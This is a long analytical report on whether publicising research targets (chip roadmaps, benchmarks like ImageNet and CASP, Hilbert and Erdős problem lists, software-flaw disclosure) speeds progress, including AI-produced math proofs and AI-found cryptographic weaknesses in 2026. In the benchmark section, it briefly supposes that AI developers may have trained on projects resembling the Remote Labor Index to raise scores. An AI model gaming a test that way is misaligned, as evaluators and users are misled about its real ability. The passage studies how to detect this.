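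NIH records could provide a more direct test, because the agency also publishes announcements that invite research on a subject without setting money aside for it. Myers left these out because he wanted calls with a clearly defined subject and budget. Comparing the two kinds of announcement would help show how much of the response comes from naming a subject and how much from the money set aside for it.

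FQxI's *Risky Business* describes research on the "pivot penalty", which found that papers have worse prospects the further their authors move from their previous work. The many scientists who switched to COVID-19 research during the pandemic faced the same penalty, even though the topic was extremely urgent and well known. The penalty was about the same for young and old scientists, so losing an established reputation is unlikely to be the main cause. The newcomers' papers often fit poorly with the standards of their new field.

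People who are just starting out have less to give up. Nearly half of the new entrants to the prizewinning topics that Jin and colleagues studied were publishing their first paper. But *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that students who want to change discipline face a penalty as early as doctoral admissions. A recommendation from somebody who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of that penalty. Students who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional research. A student who picks a new topic within the same discipline avoids most of these difficulties, and is probably the easiest person for a roadmap to influence.

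Specialists in neighbouring subjects can also move into a field without being paid to. Myers cites research by Azoulay and colleagues, which found that they do so after prominent scientists in the field die. The death had apparently removed a barrier, such as a powerful competitor or gatekeeper.

Such people may be few compared with all of biomedicine but many compared with those already working on the topic. The closest 1 per cent of the scientists in Myers's data would be about 1,400 people. If a roadmap persuaded 5 per cent of them, or 70 people, to take up a topic, it would add 3.5 per cent to a workforce of 2,000 but 70 per cent to a workforce of 100. A recommendation without money could therefore matter a good deal for a small topic close to a large field, while hardly affecting a topic that is already large or far from everyone's expertise.

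### The semiconductor roadmap

The computer chip industry offers the strongest case that a roadmap sped up a field. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) traces the industry's habit of planning by the calendar to Gordon Moore of Fairchild Semiconductor, who predicted in 1965 that the number of devices on a chip would double every year. Later versions of the prediction were slower, but manufacturers kept planning for the next generation of chips to arrive by a set date.

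American chipmakers founded SEMATECH, a research consortium partly funded by the government, in 1987. Its early plans drew heavily on industry-wide roadmap workshops held from June 1987 to March 1988, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). A group drawn mostly from SEMATECH and chaired by Bill Howard of Motorola wrote the first roadmap for the whole industry in 1992. A second followed in 1994, and the effort became international at the end of the decade.

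The roadmaps gave a date for each generation of chips and listed what every part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve by then. A chipmaker cannot print smaller circuits until other companies supply better lenses, light sources, chemicals and testing equipment, and, as with the electric aircraft's motor and battery, none of these is much use without the rest. A lens manufacturer could see from the roadmap when its customers expected to need a better lens, and could be somewhat confident that the chemicals would be ready at the same time.

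The people who wrote the roadmap also worked for the companies that would buy the equipment. A supplier could therefore read its dates as a sales forecast, although they were not binding orders. Most scientific roadmaps give their readers much less reason to expect a paying customer.

During the 1990s the interval between generations fell from about three years to two. The roadmap committee changed its own schedule in the late 1990s, partly because of what the technology allowed and partly because of competition, according to a National Academies account of a workshop talk. If the cost of making a chip stays the same and the number of devices on it doubles every *T* years, the cost per device falls each year by

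1 − 2^(−1/*T*)

This is 21 per cent when *T* is three years and 29 per cent when it is two, the same figures the speaker gave for processing prices. Over ten years, the slower rate would cut the cost to about 1/10 of its starting level and the faster rate to about 1/32.

Economists who have studied the shift to a two-year cycle do not give the roadmap most of the credit. Dale Jorgenson's *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, in Issues in Science and Technology, dates the shift to 1995 and attributes it to intensifying competition. The 1994 roadmap had put two successive generations in 1998 and 2001, and the 1997 edition moved them to 1997 and 1999. If Jorgenson's date is right, the member companies sped up first, and the committee seems to have revised the roadmap to catch up.

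The shorter cycle does not fully explain the fall in prices either. By the workshop speaker's calculations, it should have cut memory chip prices by 41 per cent a year, or by 50 per cent if the chips stayed the same size. Prices fell by about 60 per cent a year between 1995 and 1999. Flamm accepted that the cycle had shortened but argued that technology alone could not account for the steeper decline. Competition can lower prices by cutting profit margins, so prices are an imperfect measure of technical progress. The internet boom also gave chipmakers more customers and more reason to invest.

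One argument for the roadmap is that it made companies compete harder, because once they all knew the official date for the next generation, each had a reason to get there a little earlier. This is plausible, but nobody can say how much the roadmap, public research funding and the industry's joint research each contributed, because all three arrived at about the same time and there was no comparable chip industry without a roadmap.

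It is hard to tell whether a proposed goal deserves credit for later progress. A government advisory committee proposed skipping a generation of memory chips to make one-gigabit chips by 2000. According to the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), chipmakers disliked the idea and reached one gigabit anyway by going through the generations faster. Someone who knew only the target and the outcome might have credited the proposal.

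The end of the semiconductor roadmap does not show whether it had sped up progress. The last international edition appeared in 2016, when only a few companies could still afford to make the most advanced chips and a plan for the whole industry had become less useful. A broader roadmap for devices and systems replaced it. But progress had slowed before then, so the end of the roadmap cannot have caused the slowdown. Prices were already falling more slowly in the early 2000s, and in 2015 Intel said that its generations were coming closer to two and a half years apart. After the roadmap ended, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC kept up a two-year rhythm, starting volume production of new generations in 2018, 2020 and 2022.

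The roadmap probably helped suppliers prepare for the same dates, which would have been hard to arrange through private contracts alone. The evidence that it caused the acceleration of the 1990s is much weaker.

### Lists of neglected topics

Some lists name topics because few people work on them. These lists should be easier to evaluate than a roadmap for a whole industry, because researchers can compare, for example, a neglected protein on the list with an equally neglected one that is not on it.

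In 2013 the NIH launched a programme to study three families of proteins that might be useful drug targets. *Illuminating the Druggable Genome (IDG)*, a page from the NIH centre NCATS, says that the first awards followed in 2014 and that the programme began as a three-year pilot. The programme paid for a central store of information and new research tools. No published study appears to have compared publications on the listed proteins with those on similar unlisted proteins, before and after the launch. Even a good comparison would measure the combined effect of the list, the grants and the tools.

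A list alone may not do much. Experiments that test thousands of genes at once often find understudied genes among the interesting results, but researchers tend to put the familiar genes in the titles and abstracts of their papers. They have already seen the neglected genes and passed over them, perhaps because well-known genes have better research tools and a larger audience.

Outbreaks can make it hard to tell whether a list of dangerous diseases increased research on them. The World Health Organization's 2018 list of priority diseases for research included SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses. Two years later COVID-19 set off an enormous increase in coronavirus research, and it would be very difficult to separate the list's effect from the pandemic's.

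The First World War offers the closest thing to a test of whether naming research problems without funding them speeds up work on them. In *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, Gross and Sampat (2025) collected wartime lists of medical problems that the war had created. The US government had no programme to direct and fund research on these problems. They compared publications on the listed problems with those on other subjects, and found little evidence that the war had increased scientific activity on the listed ones. This is only suggestive, because the lists recorded what troubled army doctors and were not necessarily appeals to scientists. American medical research was also much smaller then, and the country fought for only 19 months.

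### Directed medical research in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the US government's Committee on Medical Research funded work at universities, companies and hospitals. It signed about 570 contracts between 1941 and 1945, at a cost of roughly $400 million in today's money. The military helped set the priorities, and expert panels graded the proposals. The committee managed the projects closely. It circulated progress reports, brought researchers together, and added money to projects or ended them as results came in.

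Gross and Sampat sorted 5.5 million papers from 1930 to 1970 by subject and compared subjects with at least one wartime contract to those with none. They split the funded subjects by how much scientists had published on them before the war.

| Funded subjects | Before the war | During the war | By 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little studied before 1940 | little growth | rapid growth | still 50 to 100% more papers a year than before the war |
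| Well studied before 1940 | already growing | rapid growth | back to the 1940 level |

*Estimates are relative to subjects without a contract.*

The results for little-studied subjects are more convincing, because research on those subjects was not already growing faster than research on others. Although the committee wanted practical results, basic research on these little-studied subjects rose by 40 to 50 per cent, somewhat more than clinical research. The long-term gains were smaller for the diseases the committee had prioritised than for drugs and human physiology. Research on malaria drugs rose sharply during the war and then declined.

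Gross and Sampat also checked whether later NIH grants explained the lasting growth, since the agency took over the committee's unfinished contracts. Their results barely changed when they accounted for which subjects the NIH had funded. They think the effects lasted because researchers went on using the tools, drugs, skills and collaborations developed during the war. A company that had learned to make penicillin could use the same methods to look for other antibiotics, as Pfizer did.

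The comparison does not show how much medical research gained as a whole, since some scientists must have left other subjects to work on military problems. Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the NIH's grants programme after the war, wrote that "promising bypaths often had to be by-passed" in wartime. He thought such side leads often produced more important findings than the main line of research, and promised scientists that the NIH would leave them free to pursue them.

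Money aimed at one disease can help with others, which makes the total effect of the funding even harder to judge. Sampat's *Taking Stock* describes a study by Azoulay and colleagues in which an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.3 more private-sector patents. By a rough calculation, about half of those patents concerned diseases outside the funding institute's main area.

Very little of the wartime success came from naming the right subjects. Scientists already knew in 1940 that penicillin killed bacteria and might be very valuable, but no American company was making it and nobody knew how to produce enough even for research. The committee helped persuade companies to take part, passed information between them and government laboratories, and paid for clinical trials. Another agency helped the companies expand production, and by 1944 they could supply the whole military.

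At the start of the war, the committee thought chemists were more likely to achieve large-scale production by synthesising penicillin than by growing it from mould, and it spent a good deal on synthesis. The synthetic programme failed, and the troops got their penicillin because the committee had also supported production from mould.

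## Public benchmarks and lists of open problems

A benchmark or a famous unsolved problem can attract effort for decades with little money attached, whereas grants and prizes pay people to pursue a target.

In a typical benchmark, entrants develop their methods on a fixed set of examples with correct answers. The organisers then score every entry on a second set, whose answers they keep hidden, and publish a ranking. A program that has only memorised the published examples will do badly on the new ones, so a high score is fairly good evidence that a method works. Others can see from the ranking which method to copy or beat.

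### ImageNet

In 2009 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that grew to more than 14 million. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran a yearly contest using part of it. Entrants could train their programs on about 1.2 million photographs, and the programs then had to sort new ones into 1,000 categories, including many dog breeds. A program made five guesses for each photograph, and it counted as an error if none was right.

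| Year | Winner's error rate, using only the contest's own images |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% |
| 2016 | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 2.3% |

A researcher who sorted 1,500 of the photographs himself got 5.1 per cent wrong, and by 2015 the winning entries had a lower error rate than he did.

The big drop in 2012 came from a University of Toronto team that used a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of simple connected units. The runner-up used older methods and got 26.2 per cent wrong. Within two years nearly all the leading entrants had switched to neural networks.

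The contest's own contribution is harder to determine. Cuéllar and colleagues attribute the breakthrough mainly to computers 10,000 times faster and to 10,000 times more labelled data, and much less to new algorithms. Neural networks were also succeeding outside the contest. In 2011 a Swiss team's network had beaten people at recognising traffic signs, and several companies were adopting the method for speech.

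The same people produced the data and ran the contest, so nobody can fully separate their effects. But the contest gave sceptics a result that was hard to dismiss, because it tested both methods on the same photographs and the gap was very large. It probably persuaded computer vision researchers to switch to neural networks a year or more sooner than they otherwise would have, though neural networks would probably have succeeded without it.

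### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists long wanted to predict the shape from the sequence. In 1994 John Moult and his colleagues started CASP, a contest held every two years, to test how well anyone could do this. Laboratories tell the organisers about proteins whose shapes they are about to determine. The organisers release only the sequences, and teams send in predictions before the shapes become public.

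The main score is

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

where *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, *P*₂ the percentage within two, and so on. A model with 50, 70, 90 and 98 per cent within those distances scores 77. Moult has treated a score of about 90 as roughly as good as a laboratory measurement.

From 2006 to 2016, the best team's median score on the hardest proteins stayed at roughly 40 or below. In 2018 the AI company DeepMind entered for the first time with AlphaFold and reached about 59. In 2020 its redesigned program reached 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 across all proteins.

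The contest had existed for 24 years before AlphaFold entered, so a good public test was not enough by itself. DeepMind trained its 2020 program on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined and shared over half a century. The program also used huge databases of genetic sequences and methods that had only recently become practical. Training used the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors for a few weeks, which was modest for a large company.

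The CASP contest may have influenced DeepMind's choice of problem. Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder, has said that he looks for problems with plenty of data and a clear measure of success, and CASP provided the measure. It also made DeepMind's result credible at once, because nobody could have looked up the answers. But drug companies and biologists wanted accurate protein structures anyway, and other groups were already applying neural networks to the problem. Without CASP, the breakthrough might have come a few years later, or just taken longer to convince people.

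### What a shared test is worth

Only one economic evaluation of a shared test stands out, and it covers the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run with the Defense Department since 1992. TREC gives researchers the same documents to search and compares their results. Its aims include communication between universities and companies, and faster commercial use of research, according to NIST's *About TREC*. DARPA had asked for a test collection of about a million documents, 100 times larger than any other public one at the time.

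According to NIST, Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, estimated that every dollar NIST and its partners invested in the conference produced $3 to $5 of benefits to text-retrieval researchers. Link, Rowe and Wood (2011), in *Information about Information*, put public support at about $29 million over two decades.

The estimate relied on a survey of retrieval researchers in companies and universities. They knew the field well, but they benefited from the free data and could only guess what they would have done without it. There was no comparison with a similar field that lacked a shared test. It is still believable that TREC saved researchers money, because each laboratory would otherwise have had to build its own collection or do without. It is much less certain how much sooner better search engines arrived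 because of TREC.

Progress on the test did not continue steadily either. In 2004 Information Today reported one scholar's view that search had hit a "glass ceiling". More and more participants were matching the previous leaders, but nobody was doing much better.

### What a score can hide

Benchmarks can concentrate a field's effort. Bernard Koch and colleagues found in 2021 that machine-learning researchers were relying on fewer and fewer datasets within each kind of task. More than half of the uses they counted involved datasets from 12 institutions. Using the same datasets makes results easier to compare, but it may also narrow the search, as a promising early lead did in the genetics study.

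Researchers can also overfit, which means tuning a program to the peculiarities of one test. A hidden test does not fully prevent this, because researchers learn a little about the answers from every score. If a program gets a fraction *e* of *n* test images wrong, its measured error rate typically varies by about √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*), depending on which images happen to be in the test. With an error rate of 5 per cent and 100,000 images, that is 0.07 percentage points. A team that submits 200 equally good programs and reports only the best could gain almost 0.2 points by luck, or less if its programs tend to fail on the same images.

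In 2015 ImageNet's organisers barred a team at the Chinese company Baidu for a year because it had made at least 200 submissions through several accounts, when the rules allowed two a week. The team had claimed an error rate of 4.58 per cent against Google's 4.82, a lead not much larger than chance could have produced.

Overfitting across the field seems to have been less serious than people feared. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test by following the original method, and programs scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. But their ranking barely changed, and the programs that had improved most on the old test had also improved most on the new one. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the drop to a subtle bias in how Recht's team had selected images, and estimated that less than four points of it remained unexplained.

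Even an honest score may be a poor measure of useful work. Mazeika and colleagues tried to address this in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often evaluators judged the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

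AI companies already had strong commercial reasons to build models that could do paid work before anyone published an index of it. The index therefore probably measured this progress more than it caused it, though some developers may have trained their models on similar projects to score well. An evaluator could test for this by collecting a second set of projects of the same length and price from the same freelance markets and keeping them private. If Fable 5.2 did much worse on those, part of the gain would be specific to the index. If it did equally well, the ability would be general, but the index might still have encouraged companies to develop it sooner.

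### Hilbert's problems and the Millennium prizes

David Hilbert's 1900 list of 23 problems is the classic example of a public target in mathematics. Helbing (2012), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery by Formulating Grand Scientific Challenges*, writes that the list "strongly promoted" modern mathematics, and recommends similar lists for the social sciences. The only source he cites there is Wikipedia's article on the problems.

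Nobody appears to have compared how much work mathematicians did on Hilbert's problems with how much they did on equally important ones he left out. A fair comparison would be difficult because Hilbert was an excellent judge of which problems were important and ready to be solved. His student Max Dehn solved the third problem within months, which suggests that it would have been solved soon even without the list. Others were not settled until 1963 or 1970. Mathematicians worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for most of the century, although it was not among Hilbert's 23 problems.

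Hilbert's notebooks contain a 24th problem, about how to tell which proof of a theorem is simplest, that he left off his list. It attracted little attention under his name until a historian publicised it about a century later. The omission allows an unplanned comparison with the 23 problems he included, but he may have dropped the 24th because it was too vague, and one omitted problem isn't enough to show how much being listed helped the others.

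The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. The first to be solved was the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in papers he posted in 2002 and 2003. The prize evidently did little to produce that proof, because Perelman had been working on the conjecture since the 1990s, using a method Richard Hamilton had introduced in 1982, and he turned down the money.

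OpenAI solved a second Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been working on a rival solution and announced a stronger one in November. Two groups of experts with powerful AI were therefore working on the same problem at once. This is the crowding that economic models predict for hot topics, although the second group's result went further.

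### Erdős's forgotten questions

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions scattered across his papers, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a public website. Because the questions were already public, the website mostly drew attention to them. This makes it an unusually close parallel to an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to information that is already public raises the risk of harm, except that solutions to these questions are welcome.

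Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular. The solutions often needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. Collecting these problems and drawing attention to them very probably led to earlier solutions, although most of the solutions were minor.

The website attracted amateurs and companies as well as professional mathematicians. For example, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a public log of attempts by AI models, thanks Bloom for the site. But comparing the solutions from before and after 2023 cannot show how much the website achieved, because AI models capable of this kind of mathematics arrived soon after it did. People also announce successes far more often than failures. And according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, nobody knows how hard people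 had previously tried to solve many of these problems.

Erdős offered money for some problems, but comparing problems with and without prizes would probably be misleading. He offered larger sums for problems he considered harder or more important, and these might well have taken longer to solve even if the money helped.

Two systematic trials give a better idea of the success rate. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI system on all 353 Erdős problem statements that volunteers had by then translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It settled nine statements, which fully resolved only four problems. Adamczewski and Bloom then picked 68 of the hardest and most interesting conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026, and gave five AI models a budget of up to $300 per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent of them and the other models solved none.

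These scores may understate what the models could do, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, and because the models were run on small budgets. With more effort, AI has settled famous Erdős problems that mathematicians had studied for years, including the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. People had known about that problem for 80 years, so fame alone cannot have been enough to get it solved.

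### How AI reached the long-posted targets

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result used, on average, as much computing power as about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000.

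The release changes how a list of problems can work. Scientists need a lot of time and effort to switch fields, but an AI model can try a problem in geometry straight after one in number theory with almost no extra work. If trying a problem takes so little effort, anyone who posts a clear question has a better chance that somebody will attempt it.

Leech and colleagues report that the results cover 90 problems from an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important in mathematics. That is 18 per cent of the list, about twice the model's 9 per cent success rate on everything it tried. The model might do better on prominent problems because mathematicians already have partial results on them, or because OpenAI put more effort into them. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two rates may not cover the same set of attempts and some results solve only special cases.

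The evidence of extra effort is clearer for the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the zeros of a certain function that matter for prime numbers lie on a single line. In October, OpenAI's model proved that none lie outside a strip around that line, which nobody had proved before. OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, so the company evidently gave the famous problem special treatment.

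Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a *Quanta* report that Alpöge had guided Claude through months of repeated work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, he started in a simpler setting, then moved the search to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the 17 million lines of code as a correct proof.

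The hypothesis had been on Hilbert's list for 126 years and on the Clay Institute's for 26. Its fame almost certainly helped to draw both companies to it, but the new factor was AI. Even informed observers did not expect a solution so soon. Williams reports that forecasters with strong records had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10 per cent, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis.

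The proof also depended on work that had other aims. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. If a list had persuaded many of the mathematicians who produced it to work directly on the Riemann hypothesis, some of the necessary results might not have existed in 2026.

Matrix multiplication shows that a public record can keep researchers working on a problem without leading them to a solution. The usual way of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps. Volker Strassen found a faster way in 1969, and researchers have competed to lower the exponent ever since. It had fallen to about 2.376 by 1990, but it fell only about 0.004 further by 2024. Most of the later improvements refined a single approach, and theorists showed in 2014 that broad versions of that approach could not lower the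 exponent below about 2.3.

Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes an OpenAI model's October proof that matrix multiplication can have an exponent of 9/4. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes the November proof that no lower exponent is possible. This rules out an exponent of 2, which many researchers had pursued for decades. The October result appeared with some 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, which suggests that it came from general progress in AI, though the problem's fame may be why someone gave it to the model.

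In short, posting these targets probably affected which problems AI solved first more than it affected how quickly AI became able to solve them.

Solving a problem also achieves less than understanding it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) used AI to write a 265-page guide to the proof, but the guide still relied on 13 statements it did not prove. After the October release, an advisory group of mathematicians warned that research "cannot consist only of understanding results produced by AI labs". If mathematicians spend the next few years explaining proofs of famous conjectures, they will miss other discoveries they would have made in that time.

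### Posted and unposted problems

To measure the effect of posting a problem, researchers need equally hard problems that nobody has posted. The First Proof project partly meets this need. In each round, its contributors supplied ten questions from their own research that they had already solved but never put online. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple of the first ten had been open for years before the contributors solved them. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the organisers ran four AI systems in the second round, and that answers to seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

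AI models can therefore solve research problems that have had no publicity. But all of these problems had short proofs, so they were probably easier than a typical famous conjecture. The project also had no matching set of posted problems for comparison.

A better experiment could start with several hundred open questions from published papers, none of them on a well-known list. Experts would pair questions of similar difficulty and interest, and the experimenters would toss a coin to choose which one in each pair to post on a prominent website. Every few months, they would run the latest AI models on both groups with the same budget for each question. Success on the unposted questions would show how much general progress in AI could achieve without publicity. If people and companies solved many more of the posted questions over the next three years, the difference would be due to posting.

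If 10 per cent of unposted questions were solved in that time and posting doubled the rate, about 200 questions in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If posting raised the rate only to 15 per cent, each group would need nearly 700 questions, which is far more than any human grand challenge could supply but well below the 4,000 problems that OpenAI attempted. At $300 a question, a single run on 400 questions would cost up to $120,000. The experimenters would also have to ask the solvers what other work they had set aside.

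## What public warnings did in weapons research, biology and computer security

People who post open problems want them solved, whereas people who warn about a weapon or a security flaw hope nobody will exploit it. Their warning still has to include enough detail for defenders to act. Whether it does more harm than good depends on how well known the idea already was, whether the warning led anyone capable of using the idea to do so, and how much it helped defenders.

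Computer security has the best data on these questions, because researchers publish tens of thousands of software flaws a year and security companies record attacks on millions of machines.

### Attacks before and after a flaw becomes public

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, studied 18 flaws that attackers had used before the public knew about them. Their data came from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software between 2008 and 2011. Before disclosure, the attacks went on for 312 days on average, and 15 of the flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the machines. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

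The largest figures probably exaggerate the change. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure but detections afterwards, because antivirus software generally cannot recognise an attack until somebody has identified it. They also had no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret, and a flaw may become public because attacks on it are already spreading. Still, attackers evidently follow disclosures closely. Of the other flaws from those years that attackers eventually used, 42 per cent were attacked within 30 days of publication.

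Ransbotham and Mitra made a more useful comparison, between full and limited disclosure of software flaws. Under full disclosure, whoever finds a flaw publishes it immediately. Under limited disclosure, the finder first tells the software's maker or a coordinating body, which gives the maker time to prepare a fix. Although the total volume of attacks was about the same, full disclosure led to earlier attacks on a larger share of the potential targets. This effect was larger when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of periods when security staff are busy.

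People who choose full disclosure may find different kinds of flaws from people who don't. Limited disclosure only delays publication, so comparing it with full disclosure cannot show what lasting secrecy would have achieved.

Disclosure also puts pressure on software makers to fix flaws. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that disclosure made a company almost two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes a flaw. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days to 52 over the three years to 2021, though the team had no comparison group to show whether the deadline caused the drop.

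A fix protects only people who install it, and attackers can study the fix to find out what was wrong. Bilge and Dumitras describe one study that concluded disclosure improves security and another, with less data, that found no strong evidence of this. Neither side denies that attacks increase after disclosure, and supporters of full disclosure are counting on the increase to make companies act.

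Attackers have become much faster since then. The security company Mandiant put the average time between a fix and the first known attack at 63 days in 2018 and 2019, but at only five days in 2023. Another company, VulnCheck, reported that 32 per cent of the flaws it added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2025 were attacked on or before the day of disclosure, up from 24 per cent in 2024. If an attack began before disclosure, the disclosure cannot have given the attackers the idea, and the warning mainly helps defenders.

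Most disclosures have no visible effect on attackers. VulnCheck counted 768 flaws with a first reported attack in 2024, and researchers published about 40,000 flaws that year. Some attacks go unnoticed, but attackers evidently ignore most published flaws. They choose ones that are easy to exploit and affect many valuable targets.

### How long a secret lasts

The harm from publishing a flaw also depends on how soon somebody else would have found it. According to *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, studied more than 200 undisclosed flaws and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of such a stockpile within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, using other data, put the rate of rediscovery at 15 to 20 per cent a year.

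If the yearly chance *r* stays constant, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*. The last row of the table is an invented case in which AI makes discovery much easier.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Within one year | Within three years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 6% | 16% | 25% |
| 15% | 15% | 39% | 56% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% |

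At the RAND rate, a government that keeps a flaw secret for five years will probably still be the only one to know about it. At 50 per cent a year, secrecy gives a short delay, which is worthwhile mainly if defenders use the time to fix the flaw.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in some of the internet's cryptography probably belong near the bottom of the table. Both companies say their researchers found them separately in recent months. If so, a third company may soon make similar discoveries.

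The companies told the government long before they told the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately since the summer with the National Security Agency (NSA) and another federal body. The companies said their models were progressing faster than expected on the mathematics relevant to encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA, which both breaks codes and protects government systems, feared that China might steal the work.

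The government asked the companies to pause. VandeHei could not find out whether all of them did, and the companies' joint statement did not mention a pause. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* cites unnamed sources who say all three had paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November.

On 2 December the NSA publicly urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies but gave no details. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said the discoveries were weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. They had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The dates might have helped outsiders guess which models had found the weaknesses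 and how much work it took.

The general idea was already public. In September, Pimpale (2026) had explained in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI-powered mathematics might break the encryption behind private messages and web browsing. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) describes rumours that AI companies were withholding such discoveries before the official warning. He traces some of them to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that the companies almost certainly had one or more "bombshells".

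Confirmation that a weakness exists still gives a rival more reason than speculation does to start searching, and to continue if the first attempt fails. Suppose a foreign laboratory thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a weakness exists within reach of its models, and that a year's search would have a 50 per cent chance of finding it if it does. The laboratory then has a 15 per cent chance of success in the first year. If it fails, it should lower its estimate that the weakness exists to about 18 per cent, which leaves only a 9 per cent chance of success in the second year, and it might well give up. If it knows that a weakness exists within its reach, its chance of success is 50 per cent in the first year and, if that search fails, still 50 per cent in the second.

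The companies also narrowed the search by saying that the official post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. But defenders needed that information to know which systems are safe to move to, so a useful warning would be hard to write without it.

An episode a few days earlier shows how much a determined reader can learn from a hint. Anthropic was about to publish separate research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum systems. A cryptographer who had been briefed on it posted a *hash* of the paper's title, a string computed from the title that would let him prove later that he had known it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Now It Can Be Told* that somebody recovered the full title by having AI models guess titles and checking them against the hash. The title gave away the main result. A rival has no hash for checking guesses about the withheld weaknesses, but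 can test a proposed attack by trying it.

It is much too early to tell whether anyone has started such a search because of the announcement. Any government with a serious code-breaking agency already had reason to try breaking encryption with AI, so the announcement probably affected how hard some of them try more than whether they try at all.

The gains for defenders are easier to see. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, and The Jerusalem Post reports that Google and Mozilla also sped up. Delay does harm even if nobody can break the encryption yet, because new encryption can't protect data that somebody has already copied. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the agency's view that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later.

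The warning also caused confusion. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. The headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) went well beyond the agency's wording. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to switch quickly.

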